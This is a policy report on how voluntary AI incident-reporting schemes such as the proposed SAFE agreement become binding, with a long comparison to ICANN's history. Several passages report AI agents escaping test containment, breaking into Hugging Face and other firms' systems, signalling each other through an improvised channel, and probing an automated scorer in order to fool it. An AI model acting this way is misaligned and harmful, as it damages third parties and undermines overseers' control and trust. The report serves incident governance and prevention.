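# How voluntary AI incident-reporting agreements become regulated frameworks

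## What incident reporting is for, and how a voluntary text becomes binding

AI incident reporting is the practice of recording failures of AI systems and sharing the records outside the team that saw them, such as with another company, a public database or a regulator. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have run such schemes for decades, but AI has little comparable. A few laws require large developers to report the most serious events, volunteers keep public databases, and companies otherwise decide for themselves what to disclose. In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of technology companies, published a draft of the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a voluntary agreement under which members would report AI incidents and near misses in confidence. This report examines how such a text becomes an international standard or a legal duty, and what changes in it along the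 way.

### What counts as an incident

The usual reference point is a set of definitions from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) draws on a comparison of more than thirty existing frameworks, standards and laws. It defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm: injury to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; or damage to property, communities or the environment. Health includes mental health, and property includes a company's money and reputation. Harm can also occur before a system is released, as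 when a developer infringes copyright by training a model on someone else's work.

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. Perset and Aranda class near misses as hazards, but a near miss is narrower. It is an event that could have caused harm but did not, because of luck or a working safeguard. If a model under test reaches the open internet through a gap nobody knew about and does nothing there, that is a near miss, while the gap was a hazard even before the model used it. A serious incident meets a higher threshold under the same four headings, such as a death, or a disruption of infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible. Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction free to set that threshold.

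Some definitions of "incident" are broader than the OECD's. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents, as do the editors of the AI Incident Database, the best-known public collection. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compared the European Union's AI Act with two state laws on the largest AI developers, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. They found that none of the three defines "incident". Each instead defines a narrower class of event that triggers a duty to report. The European class, "serious incident", mainly covers harm that has already happened. The American class, "critical safety incident", also includes a model deceiving its developer to escape control, if that markedly raises the risk of catastrophe. A database editor may therefore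 log as an incident what an OECD analyst would call a hazard, and a company cannot tell from either label whether it must report the event to a regulator.

Until 2026, much of what outsiders could look up about AI failures came from public databases. The AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Vulnerability Database accept submissions from anyone, which their editors filter before publishing. The OECD's own monitor, which dates from 2023, crawls news sites instead. The news-based collections came to hold thousands of entries. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that sourcing from the news favours sudden, dramatic events with coverage in English over slow and diffuse harm. A rise in the counts may also reflect more press attention or wider use of AI rather than more dangerous systems. When Mengesha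 and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, but the twelve represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases because a few entries each covered a great many. The bigger gap is inside companies, where a near miss in a laboratory does not make the news unless someone there talks about it. Wei and Heim note that the databases lack industry backing and often lack the detail needed to learn from a failure, and that most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society.

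### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during an internal test of their hacking ability, several OpenAI models left the environment meant to contain them and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for much of the field. The worst of the incident occurred between July 11 and July 13.

When Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, it had found and stopped an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent and reported it to law enforcement, but neither it nor OpenAI knew which model was responsible. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a worried customer, to ask whether the intruder had accessed its data. An internal alert went off at OpenAI on July 19. Staff traced the intrusion to the company's own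 models on July 20, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed this the next day. A week later, it added that its models had also accessed a small number of accounts on other firms' services and that it was notifying the owners of those services.

OpenAI then brought in two outside groups, METR, which evaluates the risks of advanced AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. On August 26, OpenAI published 37 pages on the incident, and METR and Redwood published 91. In July, OpenAI had said that the models broke in to steal the answers to their test. METR and Redwood, who had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity and reasoning, told Forlini that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Anyone trying to prevent a repeat needs this second account, which took an investigation to produce.

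OpenAI limited METR and Redwood's investigation to the period from July 7 to July 13. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May one of the company's teams had seen cases of forbidden internet access and an agent sending messages through an improvised channel. The people who led the response to a security incident on July 5 did not realize that the agents were talking to one another, or understand what that meant. By the OECD's definitions, the May sighting was a hazard and a fairly clear near miss, but it came some six weeks before the break-in and fell outside the period that the independent investigators had agreed to examine.

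Very little of this was disclosed because a reporting rule required it. California officials held that the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, although OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance research institute. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies and was asking the companies to log them systematically, The Decoder reported. The OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny*, an August 10, 2026 entry in a public database, is an AI-generated summary of news coverage, so it could only be as good as what companies and reporters had already made public.

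### Learning and accountability

People want incident reports to find out why something failed, so that it does not fail again there or elsewhere, and to hold somebody to account for the harm. The standard treatment of these two aims is the Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000), a study of medical error in the United States. Its committee saw no conflict in principle between them but thought they were hard to pursue at the same time.

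An engineer who notices a near miss that no outsider could have detected has a reason to stay silent if the report goes to a body that can fine the company. A scheme built for learning therefore promises confidentiality, imposes no penalty and asks for near misses and minor harm, where most of the information is. But those promises leave an injured party with nothing and the public unable to judge who is careless. A scheme built for accountability instead compels reports, gives the recipient power to investigate and punish, and lets the public see the results. The committee wanted accountability schemes to stick to deaths and serious injuries, partly because these are "easy to identify and hard to conceal", which is not true of near misses.

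Wei and Heim describe seven choices in designing a scheme: the policy goal, who sends and receives reports, what type of event they cover, how close to harm the event must have come, whether reporting is voluntary, who learns the reporter's identity, and what the recipient does next. The two goals often call for opposite choices on the rest. Wei and Heim examined reporting in nine safety-critical American industries and conclude that few schemes serve both goals, and that a government wanting both may have to build two schemes, as the Institute of Medicine's committee had recommended.

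Evidence from medicine partly supports the claim that accountability and learning undermine each other. The committee interviewed officials in 13 American states that ran reporting programmes, most of them mandatory and tied to inspection. Colorado's programme received 17 reports in its first two years, though ten years later the figure was over 1,000. Few of the states looked for trends across cases. They handled each report separately, as a possible violation, so the reports served accountability more than learning. But the officials attributed the lack of trend analysis to limited budgets and inconsistent data, and a new programme may receive few reports because hospitals have not heard of it, so this evidence cannot isolate the effect of fear of punishment.

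The Joint Commission, the private body that accredits American hospitals, tried to combine the aims in 1996. Hospitals could choose whether to report a death or other serious event, but they had to analyse its causes either way, and the Commission could put a hospital on a public watch list if its analysis fell short. The Commission kept the analyses secret and destroyed them once it had extracted the data. Hospitals still resisted because they worried that an internal review might lose its protection in court once they shared it with the Commission. The Institute of Medicine's *Patient Safety* (2004) later placed the uses of safety data along a continuum, with regulators and courts at one end. This is probably a fairer picture, because data gathered for one use can later be put to another.

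Something similar happened after the Hugging Face incident. METR thanked OpenAI for the 1,300 transcripts and called the arrangement a precedent for independent investigation. On September 29, five weeks after the reports came out, the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The group wants an injunction and no damages, and OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". At a US Senate subcommittee hearing the next day, METR's president, Chris Painter, urged that policymakers get reliable facts about what AI systems have done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, wanted developers to pay for the damage their systems cause. Both requests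 are reasonable, but the prospect of paying for damage may discourage a company from handing over transcripts next time.

### How a text gains force

Reporting rules come in several kinds of document, and they differ in who writes them and in what happens to someone who ignores them.

| Text | Who writes it | Whom it binds | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting compact | The organisations that mean to join, or a group acting for them | Members, because they joined | Whatever the agreement provides, such as expulsion or loss of access to other members' reports |
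| Open standard | Anyone who takes part in a public drafting process | Nobody, until someone adopts it | Nothing, beyond failing to fit with those who use it |
| Formal standard | A recognised body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), through its committees | Nobody, until a contract or a law refers to it | Loss of a certificate, where the user holds one |
| Official guidance | A government department or regulator | Nobody strictly, though a regulator may expect reasons for departing from it | Closer scrutiny, and perhaps a weaker defence in a later dispute |
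| Statute | A legislature | Everyone within its scope | Fines, court orders or other penalties |

SAFE is an openly drafted text that would also work as a compact. Participating companies would have to disclose certain mishaps and preserve records, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). However, the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presents the aim as learning, not enforcement.

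A voluntary text can acquire force by six routes:

- Membership contract: organisations sign the text, and what was advice becomes a promise to the other members.
- Purchasing terms: a large buyer makes compliance a condition of sale, much as White House memoranda of 2024 required federal contractors to report serious AI incidents.
- Adoption by a standards body: ISO or a similar organisation takes up the draft, reworks it and issues it as a formal standard.
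- Recognition in official guidance or a code: a regulator names the text as an acceptable way to meet a duty that already exists.
- Reference in a statute: a legislature writes the text, or the body that maintains it, into law.
- Legal protection: lawmakers shield those who follow the text from certain penalties or lawsuits, an arrangement known as a safe harbour when it rewards prompt reports made in good faith.

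These routes can be combined. The Institute of Medicine's committee wanted accreditors and group purchasers to reward hospitals that joined voluntary schemes, and wanted legal protection to keep the reports out of lawsuits. For the mandatory scheme, it asked Congress to put a public-private forum in charge of the core reporting standards. A private rule can also gain force from a state one. The Joint Commission was working with New York so that a hospital that reported to the state would count as complying with the Commission's own scheme.

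The route by which a voluntary text becomes binding can change its wording, and that effect matters as much as the force it adds. A contract or purchasing clause can leave the text as its drafters wrote it, but a standards committee or legislature takes over the drafting. The medical committee held that a mandatory scheme needs a uniform format so that reports can be added up, and a narrow scope because every report costs money to make and analyse. The AI laws fit that description. Mengesha and colleagues found the mandatory duties of May 2026 narrow and fragmented, with the California and New York laws reaching only a handful of developers. If a scheme that begins by collecting every near miss becomes law, it may well cover only a short list of grave events. Near misses would then need their own voluntary scheme or go unreported.

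## The case for industry writing the rules first

The companies that run AI agents usually learn of a failure before anyone else, and they hold the records that explain it. People who want industry to write the reporting rules cite this, and they argue that companies can agree on a text faster than a legislature or a standards committee can. Their main example is SAFE, which came out on August 4, 2026, two weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

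### The alliance behind the draft

NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on July 27 to develop open-source security tools for AI systems. The launch came during a dispute over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The Stack reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released one, Kimi K3, that performed nearly as well as the best closed models, and that the US government was discussing a ban. In NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety and Security*, the founders asked regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities".

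The Open Secure AI Alliance launched with roughly two dozen member organisations. Within eight days, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), its members included Intel, Visa and the asset manager BlackRock. Amazon joined on the day the draft guidelines came out. Several members develop their own models, including Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere and SpaceXAI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stayed out, and NVIDIA's roster does not list Meta or the leading Chinese developers.

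Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat wrote most of the first version. Cisco and CrowdStrike sell security products, Red Hat sells open-source software to businesses, and Hugging Face had just suffered the incident that prompted the work. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts software projects shared by competing companies, published the text as a request for comments. Anyone can object to a clause or propose new wording on GitHub, where the text is hosted.

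On September 2 the Linux Foundation also took over running the alliance from NVIDIA. That month the Open Secure AI Alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed SAFE as the current request for comments. The terms below are as they stood in August and early September 2026, and they may change while the text is a draft.

### What members would have to do

Axios lists three kinds of event that members would agree to report: an AI system accessing or exploiting someone else's system without authorisation, breaching confidential information, or continuing to probe a production target (a live system, not a test copy) after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised. The third is the most interesting because it requires neither harm nor certainty. It gives an operator who suspects a problem a reason to stop the agent before investigating.

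All of these events are security failures. A chatbot that encourages self-harm or a hiring tool that discriminates can cause an incident under the OECD's definition, but neither fits Axios' list. This focus is roughly what one would expect from a text that security vendors and cloud companies drafted in the week of Black Hat, a large hacking conference. If a regulator later adopted SAFE's categories unchanged, much of what the public databases record would fall outside them.

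The drafters write that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." A company must report its model's attack on a real system even if it explains that the model believed the system was a simulation. The drafters had a recent example. On July 31, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had attacked targets during evaluations. A configuration error had left the tests connected to the internet, and one attack spread to a real cybersecurity company. Without the clause, a developer could treat such an event as a testing mishap and not report it. Intent also takes too long to establish for an early report to depend on it. METR and Redwood Research needed weeks to correct OpenAI's first account of its models' motive.

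Members would also have to report certain near misses. This is the most ambitious duty in the draft, because outsiders rarely see near misses and so can rarely tell when a member fails to report one. The duty is meant for sightings like the one at OpenAI in late May, weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. Whether that sighting would have qualified depends on the threshold the drafters settle on.

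After a reportable event, the member must preserve the evidence. TinyFish (2026), a software vendor's newsletter, counts nine categories, including the prompts, the traces (step-by-step logs of what the agent did), its tool calls (such as requests to run a program or open a page) and the permissions it held. THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) adds software configurations, the versions of the model and its safeguards, the moments when a person approved an action, and a complete timeline.

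TinyFish argues that such a list does more than describe incidents, because the institution cannot see an event that leaves none of this evidence. That seems too strong, since the event triggers the duty to report, even for a member with poor logs. But other companies learn very little from a report without traces, and the list's main effect may well come before any incident, when companies use it to decide what to log.

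Axios, Cybersecurity Dive and TinyFish between them give the timetable:

| Deadline | What the member does |
|---|---|
| Immediately, or as soon as possible | Notifies the organisations that the event affected |
| 72 hours | Notifies customers after a credible exposure of their data |
| 4 business days | Sends SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publishes preliminary findings, where security, legal and investigative constraints allow |
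| 90 days | Gives an update on the repairs |

The 30-day public report is the least certain item on the list because it has an exception for legal constraints, and a company facing a lawsuit or an official inquiry can nearly always cite one.

OpenAI's conduct in July suggests that a company that takes disclosure seriously can meet most of SAFE's deadlines. OpenAI had signed nothing, yet it told the public a day after tracing the intrusion to its own models. A SAFE member would have had four business days just to file a confidential report. OpenAI was slower to tell the other firms whose services its models had reached, and it published its full account a week after the 30-day mark, though the July disclosure could arguably count as preliminary findings. But the deadlines cannot make a company notice an incident. If the clock starts only when a member knows that its own system is responsible,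 it would not have been running in the days before OpenAI's first internal alert.

### From reports to controls

Once SAFE has a report, its reviewers would examine the model, its safeguards, its tools, the environment it runs in, the monitoring, the people operating it, and its outside suppliers, according to the Linux Foundation. THE Journal reports that they would also ask whether a cloud, evaluation, data or tooling partner had undone a control that everyone assumed was working. This broad scope suits the summer's incidents. The fault that let Anthropic's models reach the internet was in the configuration of a test, so an inquiry limited to the model would have missed it.

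The reviewers would look for failures that recur across members and write controls to prevent them, which other companies could install and check. To keep agents from reaching real systems by accident, the draft suggests blocking all outgoing network traffic unless someone has specifically allowed it, and giving the agent a list of permitted targets. It also suggests that someone other than the test's designers check that the test environment is sealed, and that the agent stop automatically when the limits of its task are unclear. SAFE could publish some of these controls as reusable tests, or as detection rules that companies load into their monitoring software.

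Security engineers already know all of these controls, but they lack evidence about how often each one fails in practice and what happens when it does. Pooled reports from many companies could supply that evidence. This is the most convincing part of the proposal, because a regulator could require companies to isolate their tests but would struggle to specify how without knowing how earlier tests leaked.

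The draft is less specific about who sees the results. SAFE may publish some findings, subject to safety considerations. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations development official, objects that "safety" could come to mean protecting the reputation of the company whose system failed. Accascina would let that company correct errors and point out concrete risks, but not decide alone whether publication is safe. Individual reports would stay confidential, while the lessons would be public by default, with any exception narrow, documented and time-limited.

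Membership would be open to model developers, companies that deploy AI, their business customers, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure. Government agencies could take part as "non-controlling observers". The draft does not provide for a public body to hold the reports.

SAFE would not replace any legal duty. The Linux Foundation describes it as respecting existing legal, contractual and regulatory obligations, and TinyFish quotes the draft's wording that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". A member that owes a report to a state or to the European Union must still send it, and filing with SAFE would not protect the member from a fine or a lawsuit over the same event, because the draft has no safe harbour. Aviation's confidential scheme withholds its legal protection from people who report crimes or deliberate violations.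 TinyFish points out that such exclusions would have no effect in SAFE while it offers no legal protection.

### The drafters' argument

NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* argues that defenders must move "at agent speed". The alliance did move quickly, releasing a draft eight days after its own launch. Five weeks later, on September 9, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Trump administration's new framework for advanced AI included no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that models cause before release. The Hugging Face break-in was such an incident. Accascina, who wants public institutions involved from the start, accepts the point about speed and thinks industry should keep building.

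Although the alliance wrote SAFE quickly, nobody could file a report with it when it was published, and it had no launch date. A fairer comparison of speed would look at when the industry's scheme and the government's each receive their first report.

The drafters also base their case on practical knowledge. According to the Linux Foundation, each company now investigates its own AI failures and keeps the lessons to itself. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports support for this argument among security practitioners outside the drafting group. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, explained that AI incidents do not fit the existing system for reporting software flaws, in which each flaw gets an identifier and the vendor issues a patch. When a model finds and uses access that it should not have had, there is often nothing to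 patch, and the model may not behave the same way twice. Krell expects reports of near misses to be the most useful, because an agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news, even though other companies running similar agents would very much want to know about it.

Justin Philip Flores gave an example of the problem in the comments under Accascina's article. An agent called ROME, which the Chinese company Alibaba was training, got out of its environment, and a cloud firewall caught it. The team first took this for an ordinary security incident, and identified its own agent as the cause only after matching the times in the firewall's log against the training records. The incident then appeared as an anecdote in a much longer technical paper, and the press didn't pick it up for months. Flores meant this as a criticism of relying on developers to volunteer what they know. The case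 also supports the drafters, because the Alibaba team did volunteer the information but had no obvious place to send it where other developers would look.

Both NVIDIA and the Linux Foundation compare SAFE to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which American pilots and others send confidential accounts of mistakes and close calls. Justin Boitano, an NVIDIA vice president, told Axios that the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and monitors everything it does, is the agent's flight recorder. He reasoned that if experts had access to the recorder after an accident, they could work out better controls. This comparison conflates two institutions. NASA's scheme collects what people choose to write down, and its protection doesn't cover accidents. Flight recorders belong to accident investigation, where officials have the legal power to take them without the airline's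 consent. SAFE relies on companies to volunteer the kind of evidence that accident investigators can demand. That is a lot to ask, since full traces can embarrass a company far more than a paragraph from an engineer.

Companies have exchanged threat intelligence for years, such as the addresses an attacker used or the signature of a piece of malware, and the alliance is counting on that habit to carry over to AI incidents. Julien Soriano, a security executive at NVIDIA, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. Jeremiah Fowler of Black Hills Information Security told Muncaster that pooled evidence spares defenders from repeating one another's work.

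Companies do share threat intelligence, but that habit may not extend to reporting incidents caused by their own AI. Threat intelligence is mostly about a common enemy, and the company sharing it appears as a victim or a bystander. A SAFE member would often be reporting that its own agent attacked somebody else, which is closer to a software vendor announcing a flaw in its own product. Vendors now do this routinely, but they started partly because outside researchers would publish the flaw anyway, and nobody outside a laboratory can publish its near misses. Soriano also made the remark in a week when a company could support the draft without committing to anything.

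Finally, the draft describes SAFE as a scheme for learning, not for blame or enforcement. The confidential report and the shared analysis fit that description. The customer notice at 72 hours and the public findings at 30 days fit it less well, because injured parties and the public learn from them who was responsible. So the draft combines two purposes that the Institute of Medicine's committee wanted to keep in separate schemes. There is a decent argument for combining them here, since a company whose agent has broken into a hospital's network can hardly keep that from the hospital to encourage candid reporting. But a member writing its confidential report on day four will know that public findings are due on day 30, and may be less candid as a result.

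### The developers outside

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, which developed the models behind the summer's best-known incidents, belongs to the alliance. Cybersecurity Dive said it was unclear, partly for this reason, how widely the guidelines would be adopted. Even if the draft had been in force in July, OpenAI would have had no obligations to SAFE.

The Stack's *Anthropic insists it's not pushing open weight AI ban, but* reports the reason Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave for staying out: he worries about the abuse of open-weight models and wants them to go through the same mandatory tests as closed ones. That objection concerns the alliance's wider campaign rather than its reporting terms. OpenAI's absence is harder to explain this way, because both OpenAI and Google signed an industry letter supporting open-weight models the weekend before the alliance launched, according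 to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

The absent companies work with the same host on other projects. Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation* names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the backers of Akrites, a Linux Foundation project that coordinates fixes for flaws in widely used open-source software. So they have no general objection to sharing security information there. But SAFE would concern their own conduct, whereas Akrites mostly concerns weaknesses in other people's code.

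Even if a developer stays out of SAFE, customers, cloud hosts and victims could join and report what its model did to them or on their machines. Such reports can show other companies what an attack looks like, but they reveal little about how the agent got loose, which another developer needs to know to prevent a repeat. After the Hugging Face incident, the company analysed more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions and still could not tell whose model it was. It also could not have known what had gone wrong beforehand, because OpenAI held those records.

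Flores asked Accascina what SAFE can offer a company in return for volunteering, since air traffic controllers can see an aircraft stray whether or not the pilot reports it, but nobody can observe an AI laboratory that way. Accascina called it a very good point and replied that SAFE would at least give everyone a common system of record, which does not exist now. This answer is modest, and probably right for a draft. Common forms and definitions would be useful even if the leading developers never joined, because a regulator could adopt them. But the answer also implies that SAFE has little to offer those developers for joining.

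### Members' interests in open and closed models

The alliance exists partly to argue for open models. In its founding statement, it warns policymakers that blanket restrictions on these models would weaken defenders and concentrate power in a few closed providers. NVIDIA, one of the drafters, publishes open models and sells the chips that run them. Red Hat, another drafter, has described the proprietary models behind the Hugging Face incident as "systems we are told to trust as inherently safe", and credits open-weight models with resolving it. Commercial AI tools had refused to help Hugging Face with its forensic work, apparently because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker, so it turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. The Linux Foundation, which hosts the alliance, also favors open models in *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational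 to Secure AI*.

Closed-model developers are no more impartial. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) observes that they stand to benefit when policymakers scrutinize open models more closely. If OpenAI and Anthropic had written the draft, it would be worth checking for the opposite slant.

Incident totals could be slanted even if no one suppresses a report, because developers can't see every failure. A closed model usually runs on servers that its developer controls, so the developer has logs of its failures. When someone strips the safeguards from an open-weight model and runs it in private, the developer has nothing to report. A scheme that depends on logs would therefore tend to collect more failures of closed models than of open ones, whatever the true rates, and a member could quote the totals to a legislator in good faith.

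Judgements about causes have the same problem. The alliance holds that debate about AI safety has focused too much on the model and too little on the software around it. This view is sound as engineering, and the layered review follows from it, but it also suits companies that want regulators to worry less about who can download a model's weights. When an agent escapes, a reviewer will often find both that the model was too prone to attempt it and that the network was badly configured, and will have some freedom about which to put first.

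The draft recommends that no single vendor or industry segment control SAFE's findings, and that its processes apply equally to open and proprietary systems. NVIDIA's handover of the alliance in September partly addresses this, since one company no longer runs the body that would receive the reports. But in the dispute over open models, the members are themselves close to an industry segment, and moving the alliance to a host that shares their view does not change that. Reviewers from companies on both sides would help more, as would publishing the number of reports alongside an estimate of how many systems of each kind are in use. Recruiting those reviewers depends on developers who have so far declined to join, but the drafters could add a provision for publishing the figures now.

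## The case for public institutions taking part from the start

In the CircleID essay, Gabriel Accascina is content to let industry build SAFE quickly but objects that the draft gives international public institutions no role. Whoever runs the exchange will decide what counts as an AI incident, how to sort and investigate incidents, and which lessons to draw from them. Accascina regards these as governing functions, whatever they are called, and wants public bodies involved in them before the exchange opens.

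Accascina contributed to the US government's 1998 Green Paper on internet names and addresses, which led to the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the private non-profit that coordinates the internet's naming system. Accascina thinks ICANN's planners were right to put the private sector in charge but wrong to assume they could add international legitimacy later. In Accascina's view, SAFE's drafters are close to repeating that mistake.

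### What Accascina asks for

Most of the requests concern the pilot. Accascina argues that by the end of it, members will have settled on categories and working habits, and will hold a growing body of evidence that latecomers lack. So the text should commit SAFE to wide participation now, and every country represented should get equal access to the testing phase, without having to wait until the founders' neighbours have joined. Accascina expects companies close to the leading AI markets, even when acting in good faith, to record the failures they know in their own vocabulary. A government that buys its AI from abroad, for instance, may worry less about the security failures on SAFE's list than about a benefits system that wrongly cuts people off.

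Making lessons public by default, as Accascina demands, would also help outsiders. People develop AI wherever they can get model weights and computing power, so a closed exchange would leave many of them repeating mistakes that members already understand. Some of those mistakes would eventually hurt the members too.

Public bodies would help write the definitions and machine-readable formats for reports, help design tests, and pass on de-identified lessons, with anything removed that would reveal who sent a report or whom it concerns. They would have no veto and would not see confidential reports. Accascina also asks them to formally request SAFE's pooled findings and, in return, to offer to align their own formats with SAFE's and to train people in countries that the members do not reach.

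These requests are modest. Even a company that fears a regulator reading its report has little reason to object to a UN agency commenting on a data format. But a body with no veto can only complain if it loses an argument over a definition, so its participation is worth little unless the drafters have to respond to its objections. The drafters may not want to accept that obligation. In *NVIDIA's Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* (Muncaster, 2026), John Strand, who owns the security firm Black Hills Information Security, says many new AI security initiatives are trying to set industry standards before governments step in.

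### The plan for internet names in 1998

Every computer on the internet has a number, and the domain name system translates names such as those ending in .com into these numbers. In the mid-1990s one engineer, Jon Postel of the University of Southern California, still did most of the work on the central lists, under a contract with the US Defense Department's research agency. His function was called the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA). A private company, Network Solutions, registered names in .com under an agreement with another US agency. Businesses disliked the lack of competition, trademark owners were fighting over names, and a growing share of users lived outside the United States.

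The engineers tried to reform the system themselves. In September 1996 IANA and the Internet Society set up a committee that included two UN agencies, the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). The committee proposed seven new top-level domains (endings like .com) and a council to oversee them, with seats for specified groups. NTIA's *Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998), usually known as the White Paper, reports that critics found the schedule too aggressive and the process too dominated by engineers, with little input from business, and that later revisions to the plan did not win them over. This is a problem for Accascina's argument, because public institutions took part from the start and the plan still failed as "insufficiently representative" when other people it affected were left out.

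The US government then took over the drafting through NTIA, the part of the Commerce Department that handles telecommunications policy. NTIA's *Improvement of Technical Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998), known as the Green Paper, proposed that a new private non-profit manage names and numbers. Its board would have fifteen seats: three for the regional bodies that hand out numbers, two for the technical community, two for companies that register names, seven for users and one for the chief executive. Government officials could not serve on it. The United States would give up its oversight by September 30, 2000. NTIA chose that date to balance the fear that an untested body would take over too early against the fear that the government would never give up control.

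More than 650 comments arrived, filling some 2,000 pages by Becky Burr's count. Burr, who ran NTIA's international work, told a House subcommittee that the comments showed nearly a consensus for a private non-profit. A few commenters wanted the UN or the ITU to run the system instead. The EU's member states and the Commission sent a joint reply in March with several criticisms, according to the European Commission's *Internet Governance* (1998). Other critics wanted a diverse board and an explanation of how the new body would be accountable and transparent, according to ICANNWiki's *Green Paper*.

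In response, NTIA used the White Paper, published in June, to drop its plan to add up to five top-level domains itself and to leave the rules for registrars, the companies that sell names, to the new corporation. It also replaced the proposed regulation with a statement of policy that had no legal force. But NTIA still held that neither governments nor intergovernmental organisations should take part in managing names and addresses, though they could advise the corporation in a "non-voting advisory capacity". SAFE's draft offers government agencies much the same position, as "non-controlling observers". In July the European Commission (1998) asked member states to press for "a more international approach" and to get European organisations into the new corporation.

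On October 2, IANA submitted a proposal on behalf of ICANN (Burr, 1998), and in November the Commerce Department signed an agreement with the new body. The White Paper had no legal force, but it took effect through contracts, first between the government and ICANN and then between ICANN and the companies that register domain names. Most of those companies could not enter the business without such a contract, so the White Paper came to bind the entire industry.

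### Eighteen years of American oversight

The United States did not leave in 2000. The Commerce Department kept renewing its agreements with ICANN, and changes to the root zone, the master list of top-level domains, still needed its approval. Other governments objected to one state holding this power. At the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN conference that met in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005, several of them wanted an intergovernmental body to take over. The United States declared in mid-2005 that it would keep its role. The Tunis meeting later that year left ICANN in place and called for the creation of the Internet Governance Forum, where governments, companies and campaigners discuss policy without making decisions.

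The dispute returned in 2012 at an ITU treaty conference in Dubai. Russia, China and several Arab states drafted a clause giving all states equal rights to manage internet names and numbers, then withdrew it. A year later, Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance made American oversight of the root zone much harder to defend, even though the root zone had nothing to do with surveillance.

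In March 2014 NTIA announced that it would hand over its role, but said it would reject any plan to replace it with governments or an intergovernmental organisation. The negotiations took two years, largely because many participants would not accept the end of American oversight until ICANN answered to somebody else. The last contract lapsed at the end of September 2016. Under new bylaws, five groups within ICANN, including its committee of governments, can act together to reject the budget or remove directors. An independent panel can also issue binding rulings that ICANN has broken its bylaws.

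Private leadership achieved a lot in those eighteen years. The naming system kept working, with one root, while the number of internet users grew enormously, and registrars came to compete on price. ICANN also dealt with cybersquatting, which is registering someone else's trademark as a domain name to profit from it. In the White Paper, NTIA had proposed asking WIPO to consult and recommend a uniform way to settle such disputes. WIPO did so, and in 1999 ICANN adopted a policy based on its recommendations. WIPO, a UN agency, shaped an important rule without a vote on the board or a veto, which is close to what Accascina wants for SAFE.

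The delay did mostly political harm. The internet kept working, but governments spent much of two UN summits and a treaty conference arguing about who should control the list of top-level domains, and ICANN had to defend decisions that its critics could always attribute to Washington. Nobody can say how much of this an earlier settlement would have prevented, since some of the governments that objected to American control also wanted more control over the internet themselves.

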